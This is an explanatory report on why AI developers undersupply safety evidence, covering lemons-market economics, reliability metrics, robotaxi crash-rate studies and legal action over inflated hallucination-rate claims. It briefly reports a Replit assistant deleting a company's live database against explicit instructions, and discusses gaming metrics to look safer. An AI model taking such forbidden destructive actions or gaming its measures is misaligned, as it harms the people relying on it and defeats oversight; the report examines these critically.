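# Incentives for AI Developers to Measure and Prove the Safety and Reliability of Their Systems

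## Why evidence of AI safety is undersupplied

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish only part of what they learn from testing them, but other people need the rest. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool wants to know how often it misses a tumour, an insurer has to price a policy on a customer-service chatbot, and a regulator or court may have to judge whether a company took enough care. The developer can usually get this information more cheaply than any of them, but it also pays for the testing, and a bad result can reduce its sales or help someone who sues it. Economists call this gap between what sellers and buyers know an information asymmetry, and have studied for more than half a century how it damages markets and which institutions repair the damage.

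Public evidence of safety has wide gaps for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves using software tools such as a web browser or a database. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searched for public documentation on 30 prominent agents. It found nothing for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had a safety evaluation of the agent itself. The index did not test the agents, so a developer with empty entries may have done careful safety work internally, but a buyer cannot tell whether it did.

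### From "safe" to a number

Safety depends on how often a system causes harm and how bad that harm is. Reliability depends on whether the system does its job consistently across repeated attempts and when conditions change slightly. A chatbot that refuses half of all requests at random is unreliable but mostly harmless, while a program that deletes the wrong files every time is consistent but unsafe. Trustworthiness is a quality of the people making claims about the system. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, an article on how developers could back up their published principles, discusses mechanisms that let developers who deserve trust earn it through behaviour outsiders can verify.

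"Our assistant is safe" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the system, the use, the failure and the comparison. For example, a developer could claim that version 3 of its assistant, when handling refund requests for an online shop, pays refunds that customers aren't entitled to in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 requests, compared with 5 of every 1,000 for the shop's own staff. The rate of wrongful refunds is a measure, which is a defined quantity with a stated way of obtaining it. The staff's rate is a benchmark, a term that can also mean a fixed set of test tasks. Results count as evidence when they bear on a specific claim like this one and are reported with their method and uncertainty.

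Assurance means checking claims about safety and reliability and reporting how far others can rely on them. An audit is assurance by a party outside the developer, against stated criteria and with access to non-public information. Certification is a certifying body's formal statement that a system or company met a published standard. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) points out that certification often follows an audit. Companies usually make the outcome public, so a failure can hurt them.

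A single accuracy figure leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) splits reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures in all. To measure whether outcomes are consistent, an agent attempts each task several times, and its score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, while one that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are 80% accurate, but only the second fails on the same tasks every time, so a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

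Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, then subtracting the product from 1. An agent that commits minor breaches (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the most severe breaches (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. A breach of the second kind could be deleting a company's live database, as an assistant from the software company Replit did against explicit instructions. Because a good average could hide a rare disaster, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

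So workable measures exist. What developers often lack is a reason to pay for them and show the results.

### Hidden quality, worked through

In a hypothetical market for AI tools that check contracts, half the tools are good and half are bad. A good tool is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, because its maker paid for testing and repairs. A bad one is worth 40 and costs 20 to supply. A sale of either kind would give the buyer and seller a combined gain of 20.

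If buyers can tell the tools apart, both kinds sell, the good ones for between 80 and 100 and the bad ones for between 20 and 40. If buyers cannot tell them apart, they will pay at most the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. That does not cover the 80 it costs to make a good tool, so its maker either leaves the market or stops spending the extra 60 and makes bad tools instead. Once buyers realize this, the price drops to 40 or less, and the gain of 20 on every good tool is lost. Without proof of quality, good tools would survive only if they made up at least two-thirds of the market, because the average value would then be at least 80.

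A credible test lets good makers sell at a profit if it is cheap enough. A maker who can prove quality can charge up to 100, which leaves 20 to spend on the proof. A test costing 15 leaves a profit of 5, while one costing 25 leaves a loss. Passing the same test would raise the bad maker's price from 40 to 100, so it would pay up to 60 to pass, three times what the good maker can afford. An expensive test therefore doesn't prove quality unless the result depends on how good the tool is. This is why gaming, raising a score without improving the system, is such a threat to any scheme of this kind.

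The reasoning comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose formal example has a worse outcome than the one above. Car quality, measured by what a car is worth to its owner, is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times that amount. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so average quality is p/2 and buyers will pay at most 3p/4. Since this is always less than p, no cars are sold, even though every trade would have made both sides better off. Akerlof counted this lost honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated customers lose.

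He also listed remedies that markets and governments have found: guarantees, brand names, chains, and licences for doctors and other professionals. Brands work because a disappointed customer can retaliate by buying elsewhere next time. But the customer must notice the defect and trace it to the product, which is hard when a failure is rare or could equally be the user's fault.

### Why silence should give bad sellers away

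One hopeful reply to Akerlof is that sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, traces this argument to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published separately in 1981. Suppose four sellers offer tools worth 100, 80, 60 and 40, and each can prove its quality at no cost. If none of them does, buyers pay the average, 70, so the best seller gains by publishing proof. Buyers now know that the remaining three tools average 60, so the seller of the tool worth 80 publishes too. The remaining two average 50, so the seller of the tool worth 60 follows. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers can infer that its tool is worth 40. Economists call this sequence unraveling. If it held in general, nobody would need a law to make sellers disclose.

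The process depends on conditions that seldom all hold. Dranove and Jin list eight, including free disclosure, one well-defined scale of quality, sellers who fully know their own quality, and buyers who draw the right conclusion from silence. Cost alone can stop the process halfway. If proof costs 15 in the example, the makers of the tools worth 100 and 80 still publish. The maker of the tool worth 60 stays in the silent pair because it gets 50 there and would net only 45 by publishing.

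The cost of testing is a serious obstacle. Measuring consistency means running the same tasks many times, and measuring robustness means running them again with reworded instructions and broken tools. Rare failures require even more trials. To claim with 95% confidence that an agent does serious damage in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs roughly 30,000 independent trials with no serious damage, because an agent that fails at exactly that rate still has about a 5% chance of passing them all. A new version of the model may require starting again. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, and a test of ordinary size reveals least about the catastrophic ones.

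Results also have to be verifiable. Dranove and Jin count a seller's own figures as disclosure only if someone independent can check them, and much of what AI companies publish does not meet that standard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 40.69 points, down from 58 a year earlier, though the size of the drop is uncertain because the questions and the set of companies had changed. Companies published many evaluations for most flagship models, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model trained on those questions can score well without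 having the ability being tested.

Standard forms do not solve this problem when vendors fill them in alone. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined the "FactSheets" in which vendors describe AI products to public-sector buyers. The FactSheets were often informative about intended uses but gave far less detail on how the vendor had evaluated the product. The study advises local governments not to rely on them for rigorous technical evaluation.

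Sellers may also know less about their products than the theory assumes. An AI developer may not know how its system fails in a use it never tried, and a duty to publish findings can make this worse. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a drug company that must report every finding on side effects runs fewer studies of them. An AI company under the same duty would have the same reason to run fewer safety tests.

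Developers face little stigma for disclosing little when nearly all of them do the same. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, and all five ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Developers may also have a collective motive for silence. Dranove and Jin argue that cigarette makers, including those with less harmful brands, were reluctant to publicise long-term harm because the news would have reduced demand for all of them. However, IBM scored 95 out of 100, which shows that extensive disclosure is possible. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which is consistent with the idea that developers disclose more when buyers ask, although 13 companies are too few to confirm it.

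### An experimental market for AI systems

Unraveling also needs buyers who understand what they see. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) tested this with 330 people recruited online. Each made 30 judgements, in three blocks of ten, about whether a skin lesion looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each judgement themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Each correct answer earned 30 coins. The researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55% of the time, based on earlier studies.

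Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy figure, which helped but could mislead, because a third of the lemons had the same high figure as the good systems. Those lemons had poor training data, which the accuracy figure did not capture. Another group, facing nine lemons, saw both accuracy and data quality and could identify the one good system with certainty.

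In theory, even the imperfect label helps a lot. When six of the ten systems are lemons, a system chosen blindly gives the right answer 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45% of the time, which is worse than deciding alone. The label exposes four of the six lemons. The four good systems and the other two lemons all show the high figure, and a system chosen at random from these six is right 65% of the time.

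Participants used the accuracy information to choose better systems, without handing over more decisions than before. Showing accuracy alone raised earnings per block of ten decisions by 36.4 coins (about 1.2 extra correct answers) when three systems were lemons and by 23.8 coins (about 0.8) when six were. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

The group with full information earned 91.4 coins more per block than participants in the same market who saw only names. Yet its members delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could know the systems were right 90% of the time. Delegating so little cost them 147 coins on average, around a fifth of what they would have earned by delegating every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this, but they did not test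 which of these was responsible.

The experiment had small stakes, fixed prices and no real sellers, and only 30 people saw full information, so it cannot show whether developers would respond by testing more. But it is relevant to how much proof is worth to them. If proof wins a good maker of contract tools only 58% of the sales it should, the most that maker can spend on testing falls from 20 per tool to under 12.

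### Who collects the benefit of a safer model

So far the seller has dealt directly with the user, but for many AI products, a provider trains a general model and other firms build services on it. Suppose ten travel agencies use the same chatbot, and another round of safety training would save each of them 10 in compensation and lost goodwill. The training would cost the provider 60 and save the agencies 100 in total, so it is worth doing. But the provider earns its money from access fees, which it negotiates with each agency separately. If it captures half of each agency's saving, it would collect 50 and lose 10, so it doesn't do the training.

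*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model of these incentives. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm may add its own safety training before the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost a firm b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where b is the penalty for imperfect training, k is the firm's own training data, n is the provider's, and β sets how fast extra data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data helps less with a firm's task than the firm's own data does.

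In Tsoy's model, when downstream firms pay a flat subscription and do some training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit, where φ is the provider's bargaining power. With equal bargaining power and ρ at one half, it invests a quarter of that amount. The model does not always predict underinvestment. Competition leads downstream firms to spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole, because each wants an edge over its rivals. Under some conditions, the provider invests enough that the downstream firms spend nothing themselves.

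Minimum safety levels, larger fines for accidents and subsidies all raise investment in the model, though strict rules cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement, a properly designed audit, and firms that know how safe the model is when they bargain over the fee. As in Akerlof's problem, firms that cannot observe an improvement have no reason to pay extra for it, so the provider's share of the benefit shrinks towards zero.

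Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, whose frequency falls smoothly as a developer adds training data. It excludes catastrophic risks. The case for relying on customers' willingness to pay is even weaker for those risks, because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

### What can change a developer's choice

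Whether a developer produces evidence comes down to whether the reward for good proof, or the penalty for having none, exceeds the cost of testing and the risk of an embarrassing result. Writers on AI policy differ over where the pressure ought to come from. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, would prefer a US federal law with fines for companies that violate set standards, backed up by private incentives. Tomei and colleagues put more weight on insurance, auditing, purchasing rules and investors' checks, while conceding that market forces alone cannot adequately protect the public. Between them, the available levers are these:

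- Sales: customers, governments among them, refuse to buy without test results or pay more for a system that has them.
- Legal protection: a developer that can show it met a recognised standard stands in a stronger position when someone sues.
- Insurance: insurers charge less or cover more where the evidence is good, and turn away systems they cannot assess.
- Market access: a law or a contract keeps a product out until its maker has shown that it meets the requirements.
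- Reputation: published results let customers, employees and investors compare one developer with another.
- Fines: a public authority penalises a company for breaking a safety rule or for making claims it cannot support.

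## Robotaxi crash rates: required reports and voluntary mileage data

Driverless taxis have some of the clearest public evidence of safety of any AI product. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and one company, Waymo, also chooses to publish how far its cars drive. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its crash record can be compared with that of human drivers, whose crashes police and state agencies have counted for decades. Most other AI products have no required incident reports, published usage figures or human benchmark. Their incident databases depend largely on press stories and volunteers, and nobody knows how many uses went well for each one that went wrong.

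### What companies must report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021 under a Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two types of system. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, do all the driving under at least some conditions. "Level 2" systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

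A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, that an airbag deployed, or that a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs a tow. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved. The duty to report applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. An allegation triggers the duty, so a company can't wait to confirm what happened.

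Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2024 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its reports on a San Francisco crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Compliance costs little by comparison. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting order, estimates two hours of staff time per report and 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry.

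NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month. Companies may ask it to withhold the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating within the conditions its maker designed it for. Because companies don't have to report mileage, readers can count a company's crashes but can't calculate its crash rate from the reports alone.

### From reports to a rate

Finding a comparable human crash rate is harder than dividing a robotaxi fleet's crashes by its miles. Waymo publishes its method and data so that others can repeat the calculation.

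Waymo counts crashes of a given severity that involve its driverless cars, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or touched nothing, because police databases would not count that car as a crashed vehicle.

The robotaxi and human crash rates also have to use the same unit. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a robotaxi collides with a human-driven car, the robotaxi company counts one crashed vehicle, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a robotaxi as safe as the average driver look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous.

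Streets also differ in risk. Waymo takes human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights the rates by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. For a robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair reference rate is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. If the fleet's own rate is 2, it is 33% below the unweighted human average and 60% below the weighted one. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

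The last adjustment is for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. After this correction, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would be 74% lower. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. It does not make this correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes.

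### Three crashes where humans would have had 57

The largest reduction Waymo reports is in crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, there would be about 57 such crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's published rates imply three, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, which is the basis for its figure of 95% fewer.

With so few crashes, luck matters. Waymo measures the uncertainty with an exact Poisson interval, a standard method for counts of rare events. If a fleet's true risk would produce λ crashes on average over the same distance, the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of λ at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

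e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 8.77

The lower end is about 0.62, the expected number of crashes at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. Compared with the 57 crashes expected at the human rate, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. The calculation treats the human rate as exact, which makes little difference because that rate comes from billions of miles.

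Even the low end of the interval is a large improvement, but the interval accounts only for random variation. Waymo puts a crash in this category if it reported an alleged serious injury or death to the federal government and the police report confirms it. Until Waymo obtains the police report, it lists the case as "unknown". Adding two crashes later would raise the count from three to five and lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

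The figure for injuries of any severity is more stable, with about 183 crashes against 1,024 expected and an interval of 79% to 85%. Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people on board to hurt, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common.

### What a perfect record proves

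Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none there. When no failures have been observed, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. The earlier figure of 30,000 failure-free trials for an AI agent comes from the same formula.

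In Los Angeles, the upper bound after 67.1 million miles is 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, it is 0.14 after 21.1 million miles, only slightly below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, it is 0.35 after 8.6 million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the cars there could still be more dangerous than human drivers even though they have had no serious crashes.

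Deaths are rarer still. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how many miles a fleet would need to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but does not report them separately, saying it has too few miles to detect a difference.

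The rule also applies to a claim by Tesla, which runs a competing robotaxi service. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the company cited this record on its July 2026 earnings call. The federal order has no "notable" category. Even if the term covered every injury crash, having none in 380,000 miles would leave an upper bound of 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, about twice the human rate that Waymo uses.

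### An outside study with different numbers

Much of the evidence so far comes from Waymo. Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says critics want more independent evaluations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, published a substantial one in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that IIHS researchers started with the federal crash reports that robotaxi companies filed between 2021 and 2024.

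IIHS accounted for unreported human crashes by removing robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, whereas Waymo added missing crashes to the human side. IIHS researchers first discarded duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred with the automation switched off. They then judged how serious each remaining crash was, counting those in which an airbag deployed and excluding those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene.

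Only 22% of 736 crashes passed this test. They included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06. The reduction is 68%, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% from chance alone. It also depends on the researchers' judgement, and would have been 53% if they had counted 50% more Waymo crashes.

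IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Police-reportable crashes in San Francisco were only 35% less common than for human drivers, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin they were 4% more common, though that figure is based on few miles. Waymo's data through June 2026 show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

Both San Francisco figures can be right because they measure different outcomes. A police-reportable crash may involve only a dented bumper, and robotaxis seem to avoid severe crashes better than minor ones. One reason may be that they can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In Waymo's breakdown by crash type, injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human level, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below. IIHS adds that robotaxis carry expensive sensors, so a light bump can push the damage over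 the reporting threshold.

Another difference is that the IIHS data end in 2024, while Waymo drove most of its miles later, with newer software. The human reference rate also depends on how each study weights a city's streets. This could matter a good deal in San Francisco, where the human injury rate, as weighted by Waymo, is more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

Insurance claims are another way to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo worked with Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), to compare liability claims for the two groups. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. By the rule of three, the true rate of bodily injury claims could still have been as high as 0.8 per million miles, at 95% confidence. A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage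 claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment.

A liability claim usually means that someone blames the insured driver, so claims partly reflect fault, which crash counts don't measure. Insurers can also use such data to set prices and safety conditions. But Waymo took part in the research, so the research isn't an independent check like the one IIHS provides.

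| Source | Outcome | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 271 million, through June 2026 | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | Any injury | 271 million, through June 2026 | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | Police-reportable crash | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | Any injury | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 81% fewer |
| Swiss Re, with Waymo | Property-damage claim | 25 million | 88% fewer |
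| Swiss Re, with Waymo | Bodily-injury claim | 25 million | 92% fewer |

### Why Waymo publishes its mileage and rivals don't

Compulsory crash reports give Waymo a strong reason to publish its mileage voluntarily. Among the police-reportable crashes in the IIHS sample, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 Cruise and 10 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Those counts alone would make Waymo look like the most dangerous of the three. Waymo's count also tends to rise as it adds cars, even if each car is getting safer. Publishing mileage lets Waymo show a favourable crash rate, which helps when it wants to enter a new city or reassure passengers.

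IIHS found that no company other than Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so it could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors. This is contrary to the theory that disclosure unravels, which predicts that Waymo's example would force them to follow. One likely reason is that a company with a small fleet has little to gain from disclosure. Over 2 million miles, the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles predicts only 0.4 crashes, so having none would be very weak evidence that the company's cars are safer than human drivers. A single serious crash would give it a rate of 0.5 per million miles, more than twice the human rate. A competitor may therefore withhold its mileage because its cars are worse, or only because it has driven too little to show that they are good.

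Outsiders who fill the gap with their own estimates can easily get crash rates wrong. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes of Tesla's driverless robotaxis in the federal data and estimates their mileage at nearly 2 million through September 2026. That makes about 12 crashes per million miles, three times the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. But the 24 include minor crashes that a human driver would never report. If excluding those left 22% of Tesla's crashes, as it did in the IIHS sample, the count would be about five, or 2.6 per million miles, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.8. Tesla's cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers or somewhat less safe. The 22% share may not apply to Tesla, because NHTSA changed the reporting threshold in 2025.

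The reports can also contain errors. The same post describes five Tesla crashes in which a remote human operator was driving, although Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged. That may comply with the order, since the system only needs to have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but it makes it harder to tell what the software did. NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that companies have reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

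### Harm without a collision

The federal order counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact. Waymo therefore had to report that one of its cars struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but not that its cars drove past school buses stopped in Texas with their warning lights on, unless the cars hit something. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into both.

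In July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, sent the industry a letter describing a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency workers. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Local media in Dallas reported that a Waymo had partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. Crash rates do not include the harm to patients when a robotaxi delays an ambulance.

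This gap means that developers could game the crash rate, even unintentionally. For example, a developer could lower its rate by programming cars to stop whenever they are unsure. Waymo's figures would include any collision with a stopped car, but not the delay to a fire engine stuck behind it. A measure of blocked roads, such as minutes of obstruction per million miles, would show this trade-off, but companies do not have to report one.

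Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too little to report a separate result. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway service and recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. City driving data would not have shown this fault.

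Pooling all the miles since the service began can also hide a decline in safety after a software update. A new release no safer than human drivers would cause about four serious crashes in its first 20 million miles, but the cumulative total would still show a reduction of about 88%. Waymo pools data from its releases because smaller samples are less conclusive, and says it tests each release against separate criteria before deployment. The public cannot check those tests as it can the crash data.

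### What new rules would change

Adding mileage to the federal form would let anyone calculate a basic crash rate for every company. NHTSA considered this when it asked for comments on renewing the order in 2026, but declined. In its May notice, it described the order as an early warning of defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said that requiring mileage would change the order's focus and add to companies' work. NHTSA can still demand the figure when it investigates a company. It also refused to require reports of near misses or independent verification of crash reports, arguing that verification would delay them. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

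IIHS instead sees the data as a way to monitor robotaxis, and its president, David Harkey, said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, but mileage alone would not solve the problem. IIHS had to judge hundreds of crashes one by one before it could compare them with human drivers' crashes.

The order lasts three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would give supporters of mileage reporting another chance to get it required. NHTSA is also preparing a separate rule on how well automated vehicles drive. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, describes it as a plan for objective, repeatable tests of "behavioral competencies" and for metrics that predict and track safety outcomes. Tests of how a car responds to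 flares or a stopped school bus would cover some of what crash counts miss. According to Claims Journal, officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends but have yet to define the competencies.

California has gone further in some respects. Since 2014 it has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes with any amount of property damage. In 2024 its legislature passed AB 1777, which takes effect in July 2026 and lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. If the state published those notices alongside mileage, researchers could calculate how often the cars break traffic laws, whether or not a crash results. State requirements may not last, however. NHTSA says that one aim of its policy on automated vehicles is to replace "an onerous patchwork of State laws", and it encourages states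 to align their crash reporting with the federal order, which doesn't require companies to report mileage.

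## Legal penalties for false accuracy claims

Robotaxi companies can decline to publish a crash rate, but a US company that advertises a performance figure must have evidence for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

A company must have evidence for an accuracy claim before making it. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, summarises an FTC complaint about an AI product whose advertised accuracy was "false or misleading or was not substantiated at the time". Under this rule, a company that guesses a figure breaks the law even if later tests confirm it. Companies that want to advertise an accuracy figure therefore have to pay for testing first, and have a reason to choose a measure they can defend.

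### A hallucination rate below one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and that it had written more than 5.4 million summaries in all. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. In a patient's summary, it could be an allergy the patient doesn't have or an operation that never happened.

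According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised that its software's rate of "critical" hallucinations was below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones was below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. To interpret these figures, a hospital would have to know how a critical error differs from a severe one, and whether the company counted errors per word, sentence or summary.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated, called the figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company makes promises without a court ruling on the facts, so it did not resolve whether the figures were accurate.

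Pieces promised that if it advertises such a metric, it will clearly disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. Alternatively, it can have an outside auditor substantiate the claim, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces also agreed to tell hospital staff how far to rely on its products. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one.

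Pieces paid no penalty. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) puts the maximum penalty under Texas law at $10,000 per violation. A court that counted one violation for each of the four hospitals could impose at most $40,000, which is little compared with the value of a hospital contract. Counting every advertisement separately could lead to a much larger penalty.

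### How one system can have eight error rates

A hypothetical example shows why the definition matters. A tool writes five summaries for each of 1,000 patients. Every summary has 20 sentences of 20 words, so the tool produces 5,000 summaries, 100,000 sentences and 2 million words. Reviewers find 200 wrong words, each in a different sentence, such as "left" where the record has "right". The errors are in 160 summaries for 120 patients. Twenty of the errors, each affecting a different patient, are serious enough to change that patient's treatment.

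| Unit | Any error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Sentence | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Summary | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Patient | 12% | 2% |

All eight figures are correct. The vendor could advertise a serious error rate of one in 100,000, while a hospital administrator who asked how many patients had an error in their records would learn that about one in eight did.

The same ambiguity matters across Pieces's 5.4 million summaries. If the company meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries, they would contain at most about 54 severe errors. If it meant one per 100,000 words, and the summaries were as long as those in the example, they could contain as many as 21,600.

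The unit also determines how much testing the claim needs. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 trials without a severe error to support a rate below one in 100,000. If each trial is a summary and a clinician needs five minutes to check one, the review would take 25,000 hours. If each trial is a word, 750 summaries averaging 400 words provide enough trials, and the clinician could check them in about 63 hours. The word-based test would be weaker evidence, because errors within a summary aren't independent. A tool that confuses two patients gets many words wrong at once.

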